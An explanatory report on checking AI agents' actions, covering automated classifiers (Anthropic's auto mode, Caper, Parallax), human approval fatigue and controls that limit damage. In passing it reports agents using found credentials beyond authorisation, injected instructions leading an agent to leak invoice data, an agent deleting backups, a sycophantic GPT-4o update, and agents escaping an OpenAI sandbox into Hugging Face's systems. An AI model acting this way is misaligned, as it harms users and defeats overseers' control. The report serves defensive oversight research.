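Anthropic also tested the classifier with other combinations of inputs. Adding the explanations and results made it worse at catching "overeager" actions, in which an agent goes beyond what the user authorised, for instance by using login details it found. With the tool calls alone, the classifier had the fewest misses but blocked things that users had plainly asked for.

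When the classifier blocks an action, the harness sends the agent the reason and an instruction to find a safer approach rather than a way around the block. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in one session, the harness escalates to the user. If no user is present, the program stops.

Early tests show what each stage contributes:

| Test | First stage alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|
| False blocks, 10,000 real tool calls by Anthropic staff | 8.5% | 0.4% |
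| Misses, 52 real overeager actions | 6.6% | 17% |
| Misses, 1,000 invented attempts to leak data | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The second stage removes nearly all the false blocks but lets more dangerous actions through. Even with a false-block rate of 0.4%, an agent that sends 200 proper actions to the classifier has about a 55% chance (1 − 0.996²⁰⁰) of at least one false block. That is tolerable because the agent usually has to retry only once. The 17% miss rate for overeager actions is much less certain than the other figures because it is based on only 52 actions, about nine of which were missed. The true rate could plausibly be from 9% to 30%.

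In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier had recognised the danger but misjudged whether the user had agreed to the action. Suppose the shop's manager tells the agent to "sort out" a customer's complaint. The classifier can identify closing the customer's account as drastic and still treat the manager's vague instruction as permission. Attempts to fix this by rewording the classifier's instructions did more harm than good.

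Anthropic made auto mode the default for most individual and team plans in August 2026, after it stopped more dangerous commands than human testers did in the company's tests. Anthropic had also asked Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, to look for attacks that got past the classifier. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that the miss rate on these synthetic attacks fell from 12% to 7% after improvements. On a set of attacks that Apollo had kept secret, the new version caught about half of those the old version had missed, and missed about 2% of those the old version had caught. This suggests that the improvement wasn't limited to the attacks Apollo had shared. The 7% isn't directly comparable with the earlier 17%, which came from real overeager actions rather than deliberate attacks.

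Most of the improvement came from giving the classifier more information. It can now check whether the agent is sending code to a public or private destination, and whether a command might discard unsaved work.

Anthropic also commissioned another company, Trajectory Labs, to test planted instructions. None of 720 attempts succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode. This is little evidence about auto mode's effect, because on average only 0.09% of attempts succeeded against the latest Claude models with no extra safeguards. The results for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol are more informative about automatic review in general. With the automatic reviewer in OpenAI's Codex, 5.83% of attempts succeeded, compared with 19.03% when the model had full access.

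An independent test of auto mode had less favorable results. In *Shall We Approve?*, Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026) used SABER, a set of programming tasks in which the obvious approach causes a specific harm, such as exposing a password. With auto mode, 14.8% of tasks ended in harm, compared with 19.7% for an agent with no check. The researchers ran Anthropic's own software and rules but used other companies' models as the agent and the classifier, so the result reflects the design of auto mode more than the product customers use.

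### The price of a stricter check

A check that misses too much can be made stricter, but this can have drawbacks, which Fokou (2026) measured in *PARALLAX*. The Parallax system checks actions in stages, with fixed rules first, then a pattern matcher alongside a small trained classifier, then a larger language model, and finally a person. Fokou fed it 280 harmful tool calls directly, as if an attacker had already taken over the agent, along with 50 ordinary ones.

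| Setting | Harmful calls blocked | Ordinary calls blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Default | 277 of 280 (98.9%) | 0 of 50 |
| Maximum security | 280 of 280 (100%) | 18 of 50 (36%) |

The settings differed only in which actions the small classifier judged. By default, it skipped seven kinds of action on which it often raised false alarms, such as writing files and sending email, and the larger model judged those instead. At maximum security, the classifier judged every action. This stopped the last three attacks but also blocked more than a third of ordinary work. The classifier caused 14 of the 18 false blocks. Its training examples were manipulative messages, not tool calls, and it treated some harmless file operations and emails as attacks.

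Both default figures are probably too good. Fokou found gaps in the first round of tests and added rules to close them before recording the final results, so new attacks might get through more often. A check that blocked 6% of ordinary actions would have about a 5% chance of blocking none of a sample of 50.

Combining checks helps most when they fail for different reasons. Suppose the shop has two checks, each of which misses 20% of wrong actions and blocks 2% of proper ones. If their errors are unrelated, only 4% of wrong actions get past both, while about 4% of proper actions are blocked. But if both use the same text and neither can predict what the action will do, they will tend to miss the same 20%, so the second check would add false blocks but little protection.

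### Trying the action first

A shell command often only names a script, which is a file of further commands. Wu and colleagues give the example of a user who asks an agent to clear out temporary files and rebuild a program. The agent proposes exactly the same short command in two projects, but the script it runs deletes temporary files in one and the program's source code and entire history in the other.

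The same command, run for the same request, can be harmful in one case and harmless in another. A check that reads only the command and the request can't tell these cases apart, however strict it is. If it blocks the command with probability b, it misses the harmful case with probability 1 − b and wrongly blocks the harmless one with probability b, so the two error rates always add up to 100%. To do better, the check needs information that differs between the two cases.

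Caper, the system that Wu and colleagues built, gets this information by running the command:

1. Caper takes a snapshot of the isolated copy of the project in which the agent works.
2. It runs the command there with the network disconnected, and records what happens. The agent doesn't receive the output yet.
3. It condenses the record into a short report of the files that changed, the secrets the command read, the connections it attempted and the output it produced. For small text files, the report includes the changes themselves.
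4. A language model compares this report with the user's request and decides whether to allow the command.
5. If the model allows it, Caper keeps the changes and gives the agent the output. If not, Caper restores the snapshot and gives the agent the reason, so that it can try another way.

The third step matters because the raw record is large and mostly irrelevant. In the tests, the record had a median size of 62.5 kilobytes per command, compared with 0.9 kilobytes for the report.

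In one test, the user asked the agent to run a tool that would copy a website to a testing area. The tool also replaced one of the site's source files with a single comment. Auto mode let it run. Caper's report contained the replaced text, so the model blocked the command. The agent then copied the files itself without doing any damage.

Wu and colleagues compared Caper with six existing systems: auto mode, a rule-based checker called CARE, three models that flag unsafe text or actions, and Zhong and colleagues' YoloFS. On SABER, 6.7% of tasks ended in harm with Caper, compared with 14.8% to 21.2% with the other systems. The researchers then built a second test with 102 pairs of tasks. Both tasks in a pair have the same request and the same innocent-looking command, but the command causes damage in only one of them.

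| System | SABER: ended in harm | SABER: finished safely | Hidden damage: ended in harm | Hidden damage: finished safely |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No check | 19.7% | 57.4% | 71.6% | 17.6% |
| Auto mode, with substitute models | 14.8% | 44.0% | 62.7% | 7.8% |
| YoloFS | 21.2% | 54.1% | 35.3% | 22.5% |
| Caper | 6.7% | 48.6% | 7.8% | 60.8% |

The results on the twins are consistent with the arithmetic. Auto mode blocked the harmful command in 3.9% of the dangerous tasks and the matching command in the same share of the twins. One of the text-reading models blocked 8.8% of each, and another blocked 14.7% of the harmful commands and 15.7% of the matching ones. Caper blocked 84.3% of the harmful commands and 1.0% of the matching ones.

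Caper's large lead on the second test is unsurprising, since its developers designed that test around hidden effects. SABER is a fairer comparison because other researchers made it. Wu and colleagues corrected SABER's scoring, which they found had counted some harmless actions as harmful, but Caper also came first under the original scoring, with 9.0% against 16.0% or more for the others. However, Caper also reduced the share of SABER tasks that the agent finished safely, from 57.4% with no check to 48.6%.

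A further experiment tested how much running the command helps Caper's judge. When the judge saw the whole conversation but no report of the command's effects, 17.6% of the dangerous tasks still ended in harm, and it blocked 61.8% of the harmless twins. The researchers then had a model read the relevant files and predict what the command would do. Harm fell to 3.9%, lower than with a real run, but the judge still blocked 61.8% of the twins because a prediction did not settle whether the command was safe. These false blocks went away only when the command was actually run.

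The judge's ability also matters. With a weaker model as the judge, the report of effects reduced false blocks from 53.9% to 4.9%, but harm rose from 25.5% to 33.3%. The report led the weaker model to approve more commands without making it better at recognising damage.

Caper's judge took a median of 3.2 seconds per command, about the same as without the report. The snapshots and recording added roughly half a second to each command the judge allowed.

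### Letting the agent judge the effects

YoloFS also records what a command really did, but it shows the agent the changes and leaves it to undo any mistakes. All changes stay in a holding area until the user reviews them at the end and decides whether to keep them. YoloFS can also ask the user before a command reads something sensitive. When Zhong and colleagues gave agents 11 tasks with hidden damage, the agents noticed and undid it in 8. In the other 3, the damage was still in the holding area, where the user could reject it.

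It did less well in the comparison with Caper. The agent undid something in 66 of the 102 tasks with hidden damage, and only 3 of those ended in harm. It undid nothing in the other 36, and 33 of those ended in harm. Undoing changes worked well when the agent saw a reason to do it, but in about a third of the tasks it saw none. The reports that Zhong and colleagues collected show a similar pattern. In 68% of those that described how the agent reacted to the harm, it carried on as if nothing had gone wrong.

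The comparison is somewhat unfair to YoloFS because Wu and colleagues recreated the parts that the agent uses and scored the files before the user's final review. An attentive user might have caught some of the 36 harmful results, though that would be a human check, not an automated one. On SABER, YoloFS had a slightly higher rate of harm than no check, but the difference is well within the margin of error. Wu and colleagues attribute its poor result there to harms that nobody can undo, such as sending a password to an outside server.

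### What a trial run leaves out

Caper observes only one run of one command, and a program whose behaviour depends on the date or on chance may act differently the next time. Harm can also build up over several commands that each look reasonable. Cordon addresses this by holding back a whole task and checking it together. Neither test included an attacker who knew about Caper and adapted to it.

Caper also covers only shell commands, and its snapshot covers only the isolated copy. A payment or email sent during the trial run could not be taken back, so the researchers disconnected the network. To try out a refund, the shop would need a copy of its order database and a stand-in for the payment software. It could then learn that the action would send $90 to the customer who placed order 4417 and mark the order as refunded, but not whether the customer's parcel had really gone missing.

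## Does human approval before an action prevent harm?

A person can discover facts that a trial run leaves out. Before approving a $90 refund, the shop's manager could phone the courier to ask what happened to the parcel. Many organisations rely on this kind of judgement. Wang and colleagues cite a study of 86 agent systems in use, which found that 74% depended mainly on human evaluation.

But a manager who gets 300 requests a day won't phone the courier about each one. Most requests are fine, and approving one takes a single click. Approval prevents harm only if people still refuse the wrong actions under these conditions.

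### One dangerous command among many

When Anthropic made auto mode the default in Claude Code in August 2026, it published an experiment that compared this automated check with human approval. A research vendor recruited 1,053 paid testers for a coding study, in which they approved or refused the commands that the agent proposed in a test environment. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Approving it did no damage, because only the text had changed. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not what the study measured.

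The testers refused 143 of the dangerous commands (13.6%), while auto mode blocked 937 (89%). The company also counted the disagreements, and the rest of this table follows from those figures:

| | Auto mode blocked it | Auto mode allowed it |
|---|---|---|
| Tester refused it | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 |

The testers caught only 6 of the 116 commands that auto mode missed, or about 5%. Adding their review to auto mode would therefore have raised the number of commands stopped only from 937 to 943.

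They also did worse in longer sessions. They refused about 17% of the dangerous commands that came early, but only about 5% of those that came after 50 or more prompts. This pattern fits approval fatigue, in which people who face many requests stop reading them and approve out of habit. But each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the comparison is between different people. Testers who click through quickly may also get through more prompts, which would account for some of the decline. Fatigue also can't explain why testers missed about five in six dangerous commands near the start.

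The experiment measured only how often testers and auto mode failed to block harmful commands, so a tester who refused every command would have scored 100%. Anthropic doesn't report how often either one wrongly blocked harmless commands in these sessions.

### Approval in everyday use

Claude Code's users approve 97% of its permission prompts, according to Anthropic. That doesn't prove they are careless, because if 1 in 100 commands is wrong, a perfect reviewer approves 99%. Users reject 39% of the agent's plans, so they seem to read at least some plans closely. But people can reject a plan because they wanted something else, and Anthropic doesn't say how many rejections prevented harm.

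Frequent prompts also lead people to switch the check off. By June 2026, about half of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that let some shell commands run without approval. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission prompts turned off entirely. Zhong and colleagues studied 290 reports of agents misusing files and found that weaknesses in user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 reports, actions ran with automatic approval, and in 31 the prompt showed a command but not its effect on the user's files.

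Anthropic also compared harm in real use. It took sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged, using only accounts that had agreed to share their data. An AI model graded how severe the harm was and how explicitly the user had asked for it. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested, such as deleting rows from a live database, occurred in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with auto mode.

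This is weaker evidence than the experiment. Nobody assigned users to a mode at random, so the two groups may have differed in skill or in how risky their work was. The percentages also cover only sessions that the safety systems flagged. Suppose the systems flagged 10 of every 1,000 manual sessions and 40 of every 1,000 auto mode sessions. Manual approval would then have 0.63 seriously harmful flagged sessions per 1,000 and auto mode would have 0.96, which would reverse the ranking. The company doesn't give the real flagging rates.

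Anthropic still recommends that users personally review high-stakes changes to live systems. In its earlier account of auto mode, it wrote that switching to it was arguably a step backwards for anyone who carefully checks every action. This is consistent with the experiment, which measured how paid testers respond to a stream of prompts, not how well a careful expert can review one important change.

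### Were the testers typical?

The testers had little reason to be careful, because the code wasn't theirs and a mistake would have had no consequences for them. Anthropic also sells the product that performed better, and has a commercial interest in agents that work longer without stopping.

*Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) suggests that a lack of stakes affects whether people rely too heavily on AI advice. Nine of the studies it covers found over-reliance and four did not. Five of the nine used paid online workers who had no stake in the task or knowledge of it. All four studies that found no over-reliance used experts on tasks that fitted their work. A few studies of experts doing realistic tasks did find over-reliance, but the evidence was much weaker.

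Low stakes can't be the whole explanation, though, because other participants with nothing at stake did much better. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 people from outside the software industry supervise an AI assistant through a simulated day of emails and travel. The assistant proposed 18 actions. Seven of them, such as reading bank transactions or permanently deleting an old timesheet, went beyond what the user had asked for. The 34 participants who had to approve or block every action blocked 59.6% of the overreaching actions and allowed 94.1% of the actions the task required. They averaged about eight seconds per decision.

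Several differences could explain the gap between 13.6% and 59.6%. Yan's participants read plain descriptions instead of shell commands and had only 18 decisions to make. They also saw seven unrequested actions instead of one dangerous command, so finding some may have given them a reason to keep looking. Not all of the unrequested actions were harmful. Of the 34 participants, 30 let the assistant phone the airport to confirm a flight, which many users would welcome. Without that action, the share blocked rises to about 68%.

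People can also do worse than Anthropic's testers. In *Are You Sure?* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026), 303 participants did realistic tasks with agents that had been turned against them in simulated attacks, and only 8.6% noticed. Human review therefore has no single success rate that an organisation can apply to its own staff.

### Too much trust in a machine's advice

In public services and medicine, an AI system often recommends a decision and a person makes it. That person may trust the system's advice too much, a tendency called automation bias. European and British law rely on human review as a safeguard, so automation bias could weaken much of the legal protection against automated decisions.

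In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) measured automation bias among 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. The cadets identified a military target, received advice from an algorithm or a human analyst, and could then change their answer. They were less prone to the bias than similar members of the public who had done the same task. Training may explain the difference, but cadets also differ from the public in other ways. Kahn and colleagues also cite a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people make more automation bias errors when the automation is consistently very accurate than when its accuracy varies. If that holds for AI agents, the shop's manager may check refunds less carefully as the agent improves.

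*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes a 2020 study in which dermatologists became less accurate when they saw a wrong answer from an AI system. It also describes a 2019 experiment by Green and Chen in which people made decisions about defendants awaiting trial. Giving them an algorithm's risk score did not make their decisions more accurate, and in some conditions it widened the racial gap in those decisions.

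Experience in the field doesn't always help. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues recruited 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany to make hiring or lending decisions. Some received recommendations from an AI system designed to be fair, and others from one that discriminated. The professionals followed the advice in 55% of cases, whichever system it came from. The European Commission (2025), whose researchers ran the study, reports that the fair system reduced gender bias in the decisions but did not eliminate it. Professional review did not correct for the discriminatory system's bias, partly because discrimination is hard to see in a single case. A loan officer may find one refusal reasonable, when a comparison of 1,000 refusals would show that women fared worse than men with the same income.

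### Approval boards for software changes

Software companies required human approval for risky changes long before AI agents existed. In many of them, a change advisory board outside the team that wrote the software must approve a change before it reaches customers. DORA, a research programme at Google Cloud, has studied whether this works. Its 2019 report (Forsgren, Humble and Frazelle, 2019) drew on six years of research and data from more than 31,000 professionals.

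According to DORA's *State of DevOps 2019*, respondents whose organisations required approval from an outside board or a senior manager were 2.6 times more likely to be low performers. The ranking includes speed, so a slow approval process lowers it almost automatically. DORA also found no evidence that formal approval was associated with fewer failed changes, which matters more for preventing harm. The 2018 book *Accelerate*, quoted in Octopus Deploy's *Change Advisory Boards Don't Work*, reached the same conclusion from surveys between 2014 and 2017.

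According to DORA, approvals slow down releases, so teams save up changes and release them in larger, riskier batches. The survey data supported this explanation but can't establish cause and effect. As DORA notes, organisations often add approvals after their software has failed. Approval boards may therefore be most common where changes are most likely to go wrong, and could prevent some failures even if the companies that use them perform no better than others.

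*Implementing technology change*, a report by Britain's financial regulator, the FCA, drew on survey answers and records of over a million changes that a sample of financial firms made in 2019. The firms' review boards approved more than 90% of the major changes they reviewed, and some rejected none all year. Major changes caused an incident 3.8% of the time, compared with 1.6% for all changes. Major changes are more complex, so their higher incident rate doesn't show that the boards were useless. But a board that never refuses a change can help only in other ways, such as by asking for corrections or making teams prepare more carefully.

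These figures predate coding agents. Harvey (2025), in *DORA 2025*, summarises newer research which found that AI increases the amount of software teams deliver but often reduces stability. Harvey mentions no new findings on approval. DORA objects to approval by outsiders, partly because people far removed from a change may not understand what it will do, but it does not object to human review in general. DORA's *Streamlining change approval* recommends that colleagues review each other's changes during development, that automated tests catch what they can, and that high-risk changes get additional scrutiny.

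### What experiments say about better review

Giving reviewers better evidence has the clearest experimental support. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) examines actions that look harmless on their own. In one example, a user tells an agent to send an auditor only the totals from some invoices. Hidden instructions in a supplier's note cause the agent to copy the raw invoice data into a file, which it then asks to send to the auditor. The auditor is an approved recipient, so nothing in the request itself looks wrong.

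Eighty volunteers each judged six proper requests and six wrong ones, using one of four versions of the approval screen:

| What the reviewer saw | Wrong requests approved | Proper requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16 seconds |
| The exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23 seconds |
| Those details, the user's original limits and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 39 seconds |
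| The same facts, organised around the action's consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33 seconds |

Volunteers who saw more information clearly missed fewer violations. The benefit of the last addition, a summary of consequences, is less certain. After adjustment, it reduced wrong approvals by 7.9 percentage points, but the plausible range runs from a reduction of 19.7 points to an increase of 3.8. It made no difference for violations that depended on a chain of several earlier steps, where volunteers approved 7 of 30 wrong requests with either version. Only 20 people used each version, and Hossain and colleagues had not registered their analysis in advance.

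Every summary in this experiment was also correct. In a separate test, the software that would produce them detected 89.2% of violations, so in practice some summaries would leave out the problem. An effects report like Caper's could supply the evidence for shell commands.

Better evidence doesn't eliminate false blocks. If the shop's manager reviewed all 10,000 monthly refunds and refused the same shares of wrong and proper ones as the volunteers in the last row, the manager would stop 76 of the 100 wrong refunds and about 1,400 proper ones. The reviews would take around 92 hours. The manager would probably refuse a smaller share than the volunteers did, because only 1 in 100 of the shop's refunds is wrong, compared with half of those the volunteers reviewed, but might then miss more of the wrong ones.

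That is a reason to send people fewer, weightier requests. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, modelled the effect with a reviewer who is reliable up to a certain number of requests and then tires. The chance that the reviewer catches a dangerous action at request number ℓ is

r(ℓ) = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, ℓ − C)),

where C is the number of requests the reviewer can handle before tiring. If C is 25, the reviewer catches everything up to the 25th request, half of the dangerous actions at the 50th, and a fifth from the 65th onwards.

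Suppose the manager fits this model and the agent makes 100 requests in a day, five of them wrong and spread evenly. If the manager reviewed all 100, they would catch 2.8 of the wrong ones on average. If a filter sent the manager only the 30 riskiest requests, and these included four of the five wrong ones, the manager would catch almost all four. Turan found the same pattern in a simulation with 125 actions by a coding agent. With C at 25, 57% of the dangerous actions got through when the system referred every action, compared with 42% when it referred only 64% of actions.

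This result follows from the assumption that reviewers tire, and Turan did not test it on people. Turan's model also starts with a perfect reviewer, while Anthropic's testers caught only about 17% even early on. Real evidence on reducing the number of requests is mixed. In one version of Yan's experiment, an AI model approved eight actions itself and referred the other ten, including all seven that the user had not asked for. Participants blocked 53.9% of those seven, no better than participants who reviewed all 18 actions. A session of 18 decisions may be too short for fatigue to matter much.

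In a third version, participants first wrote their own rules for spending, sending, deleting and reading private data. This reduced the average number of approval requests to 10.9, but their blocking rate was about 20 percentage points lower than that of participants who reviewed each action individually. They had mostly chosen "ask me" instead of "allow" or "never", and then approved two-thirds of the unrequested actions that came up. Part of this group joined after random assignment had ended, so the comparison isn't fully randomised.

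Giving reviewers enough time is sensible, but the evidence for it is indirect. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) had 36 programmers complete tasks with a coding agent that sometimes produced faulty code that passed the automated checks. The programmers found and fixed 28 of 71 such faults. They spent an average of 10.8 minutes on the tasks where they succeeded and 5.8 minutes on those where they missed the fault. This doesn't show that a longer deadline would help, because some of the extra time probably went on fixing the code and the researchers didn't assign participants different amounts of time. The programmers' confidence was a poor guide to whether they had caught the fault, since they rated it at 4 or 5 out of 5 in 34 of the 43 cases where they missed one.

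Advanced programmers fixed more of the faults (57%) than beginners did (17%), though each group had only six or seven people. Participants' prior experience with AI agents made no clear difference.

### Recommendations with less evidence

A reviewer also needs real authority to refuse. *Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance* (2026) examines Avola, a system that advises Dutch welfare caseworkers. Caseworkers officially make the final decision, but a participant from a civil society organisation pointed out that they might be short of time and might have to justify any departure from the system's advice in a report that quality-assurance staff would check. Agreeing with the advice would be much less work. This concern about working conditions does not show how often caseworkers approve errors.

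*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* recommends that reviewers give a written reason whether they agree or disagree, which would remove that imbalance. Reviewers should also make their own judgement before they see the machine's, and someone should audit a sample of their approvals. The shop's manager could read the customer's message and decide on a refund before seeing the agent's proposal. That takes longer, so it suits a few large refunds better than thousands of small ones.

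*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) reports that the AI companies Anthropic and Perplexity told the US government that approval fatigue was a central weakness of human approval. Microsoft argued that agents should refer only uncertain or high-impact actions to people. Other options include having people review a whole plan before the agent starts and marking irreversible actions. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, adds that an agent's software should not treat repeated approval as a sign of what the user wants, because the user may just be tired.

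Planted test cases can also show whether reviewers are paying attention. Airport security staff already see fake images of weapons among their X-ray scans. The shop could occasionally show its manager a clearly wrong, invented refund, with the payment function disconnected, and record whether the manager refuses it. Anthropic's experiment in effect gave 1,053 people one planted test each. It shows that such tests can measure attention, but not that they improve it.

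The closest evidence on improvement comes from Dissanayake and colleagues. Programmers caught 12 of 24 hidden faults when the previous task had failed visibly, but only 1 of 11 when a task with correct code came in between. A reminder that the agent can be wrong may therefore help only briefly. Overall, though, the programmers did no better on tasks after a visible failure than on tasks before one. Their success rate rose from 28% in the first half of the study to 51% in the second, after they had seen their earlier results. Feedback, practice or both may have caused the increase.

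A planted test also needs enough cases to measure the catch rate precisely. If the shop plants 20 wrong refunds in a month and the manager catches 10, the true catch rate could plausibly be anywhere from 30% to 70%.

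## What limits the damage when a wrong action gets through?

A manager who catches half of the wrong refunds lets the other half go out, and automated checks miss some too. Mitigating controls limit the damage from those misses. Some restrict what a system can reach or spend, and others shorten how long it can repeat the same mistake.

### Adding up the loss

The loss from a fault is roughly

decisions per hour × share that are wrong × loss per error × hours until someone stops it.

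Suppose an online marketplace, much larger than the shop, uses an AI system to decide 2,000 refund claims an hour. A faulty update makes it pay 2% of them wrongly, at $150 each. The marketplace then pays 40 wrong refunds an hour, totaling $6,000.

| What the marketplace does | Claims the update handles per hour | Hours until stopped | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Releases the update to everyone | 2,000 | 6 | $36,000 |
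| Releases it to 5% of cases | 100 | 6 | $1,800 |
| Releases it to everyone but stops it sooner | 2,000 | 1 | $6,000 |
| Releases it to 5% of cases and stops it sooner | 100 | 1 | $300 |

Halving any factor halves the loss, so the marketplace can start with whichever is cheapest to reduce. The formula suits repeated faults rather than a single disastrous action.

### Why a small release can hide a fault

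In a gradual release, the new version handles a small share of cases while the old version handles the rest. If the results look good, the organisation increases the share.

The $1,800 in the table is right only if the marketplace still notices the fault after six hours, and it may take longer. Suppose it relies on complaints from sellers, who lose money when it wrongly refunds a buyer. One wrong refund in 20 leads to a complaint, and staff investigate after 12 complaints. With a full release, staff get two complaints an hour and investigate after six hours. With a 5% release, they get one complaint every ten hours and investigate after five days. By then the system has made 240 wrong refunds and caused $36,000 in losses, the same as with a full release.

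The marketplace can avoid this by looking for errors itself. If staff recheck a random 50 of the new version's decisions every hour, they have a 64% chance (1 − 0.98⁵⁰) of finding a wrong one in the first hour and about a 95% chance within three hours, whatever the size of the release. Three hours of wrong decisions cost $18,000 at full release and $900 at 5%. If the old version also makes mistakes, staff need to recheck some of its decisions too, to see whether the new one is worse.

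Tests before a release also have to measure the right thing. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model in its chatbot ChatGPT, that made the model sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update had done well in automated tests, and the small number of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but none of the pre-launch tests tracked sycophancy, and the company decided to go ahead.

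Users' approval was a poor warning signal because people tend to approve of flattery. The company had also added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the model's training rewards, which probably made the problem worse. A longer trial with the same measures might well have looked just as good.

OpenAI began releasing the new version of its model on Thursday 24 April, and it reached everyone on Friday. By Sunday it was clear to OpenAI that the model was sycophantic. Late that night it changed the model's standing instructions, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. Limiting the damage therefore depended mostly on having an older version ready and a faster partial fix to use in the meantime. Restoring the old model couldn't undo anything that people had done on the new one's advice, and OpenAI gave no estimate of how many people the new model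 had harmed. OpenAI has since added tests for sycophancy to its launch process.

Gradual release is useful for more than new models. In December 2024, as part of an effort to improve reliability, OpenAI changed the software that collects measurements from its computers. It rolled out the change across its whole fleet, which disrupted all of its services for more than four hours.

### Limiting what the system can reach

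Narrow permissions limit the harm of a single mistake. The shop could give its agent a new access token for each conversation, valid only for that customer's orders and only until the conversation ends. If the agent misunderstood something, it could then harm that customer but not delete the order database.

Permissions can allow more than their owner thinks, as PocketOS found. The safest way to find out what a token allows is to try forbidden actions with it on a test copy. Permissions also tend to stay active after the job they were granted for is done. After a security incident in July 2026, OpenAI cut back "standing privileges" (permissions that are always active), according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026).

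However narrow they are, permissions can't stop an agent from refunding the right customer's order for a bad reason.

A sandbox restricts an agent further by isolating it. In the July incident, AI agents escaped from a sandbox at OpenAI and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI's November report, *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), concludes that the company should not rely on sandboxing alone to contain highly capable models. OpenAI now trains its frontier models without live internet access, behind several barriers. The sandbox restricts what the model may do, a virtual machine separates its work from the underlying computer, and a network boundary cuts off the whole cluster of computers. Teams of OpenAI's strongest models keep trying to break out so that staff can find gaps.

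Ordinary mistakes can leave such gaps. OpenAI tightened its network restrictions after July, but in September a model in training still reached the internet through a mistake in the settings for DNS, the system that translates website names into numerical addresses.

Sandboxes suit work that can stay inside them, such as writing and testing code. A refund only works if it reaches the real payment system, so the shop needs other limits on refunds.

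### Holding periods and backups

A holding period delays the effects of a decision so that someone can cancel it. Strictly speaking, it is a preventive control, since the money hasn't left yet. But it works on decisions the system has already got wrong, and its benefit depends on how quickly somebody notices. If T is the number of hours until the marketplace finds the fault and H is the length of the hold in hours, the loss becomes

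hourly loss × max(0, T − H).

With a 24-hour hold, a fault that staff find after six hours costs nothing, because they can cancel all 240 payments. If they take 30 hours to find it, the payments from the first six hours have already gone out, and the loss is $36,000 instead of the $180,000 it would be without a hold. A hold without monitoring only postpones the loss. Any 24-hour hold also makes honest customers wait a day for their money.

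Backups limit how much an agent can destroy, but only if the agent can't delete them too. At PocketOS, an agent deleted the backups along with the live data. Copies are safer in a separate account that the agent has no login for, or in write-once storage, where nobody can alter a file after saving it. OpenAI recommends write-once storage for records of what agents did, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*. This lets investigators rely on those records after an incident.

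Even a well-protected backup may not help if it was made after the damage began. If an agent corrupts customer records for ten days before anyone notices, and the marketplace keeps backups for seven days, every copy contains some of the damage. A clean copy may also be too old. With nightly backups, the marketplace could lose up to 48,000 decisions made since the last one.

### Caps on value and rate

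A cap can apply to one action, to one customer, or to everything the system does in an hour. Caps mainly protect against very large errors, and even a cap on the hourly total is poor at catching small, steady ones. Suppose the marketplace normally pays out $200,000 an hour and $350,000 at its busiest. A cap below $350,000 would block proper refunds on busy days, so the marketplace might set it at $400,000. The faulty update adds only $6,000 an hour, so payouts would probably never reach that cap.

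### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

On 1 August 2012 the American stockbroker Knight Capital lost more than $460 million because of a fault in the software that sent its orders to the stock exchanges. The software did not use AI. The US stock market regulator, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), investigated, and Knight settled without admitting or denying the SEC's findings. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) traces the failure back nine years.

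Knight's software split each customer order into smaller ones. An old feature called Power Peg had counted the shares bought or sold so far to determine when to stop. Knight stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but left it on its servers. In 2005 programmers moved the counter to another part of the software and didn't test whether Power Peg still worked without it.

In 2012 Knight wrote new code for a trading programme that the New York Stock Exchange was about to open. The programmers reused the switch that had once turned on Power Peg, an old feature they intended to delete. From 27 July staff installed the new code on a few servers at a time, but a technician missed one of the eight servers. Nobody checked the work, and no written procedure required a check.

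The new trading programme opened on 1 August. From about 8:01 that morning, Knight's computers sent staff 97 emails that mentioned an error, "Power Peg disabled". Knight hadn't designed these emails as alarms, and staff didn't usually read them. When the market opened at 9:30, seven servers handled the new orders correctly, but the eighth switched on Power Peg, which could no longer detect when an order was complete, so it kept sending more.

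In about 45 minutes, Knight turned 212 customer orders into 4 million trades in 154 stocks. It had unintentionally bought about $3.5 billion of shares in some companies and sold about $3.15 billion in others. Its trades moved the price of 37 stocks by more than 10%, so other investors got better or worse prices than they should have.

Senior staff saw the positions growing when the market opened, but Knight had no procedure for when to disconnect a faulty system. Technicians tried to find the cause while the software kept trading. They removed the new code from the seven servers that had been working properly, which activated Power Peg on those too.

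### The limits that were missing

Knight had several of the controls needed for this kind of failure, but nothing triggered them. The unwanted shares accumulated in an account with a $2 million limit. If Knight's positions grew at a steady pace, they would have passed that limit in about a second. But the limit wasn't connected to the software that sent orders, so the orders continued.

Knight's main risk monitor, PMON, showed positions only after trades had happened. It raised no alarms and didn't display the limits, so whoever was watching had to know them already. It also fell behind when trading was heavy.

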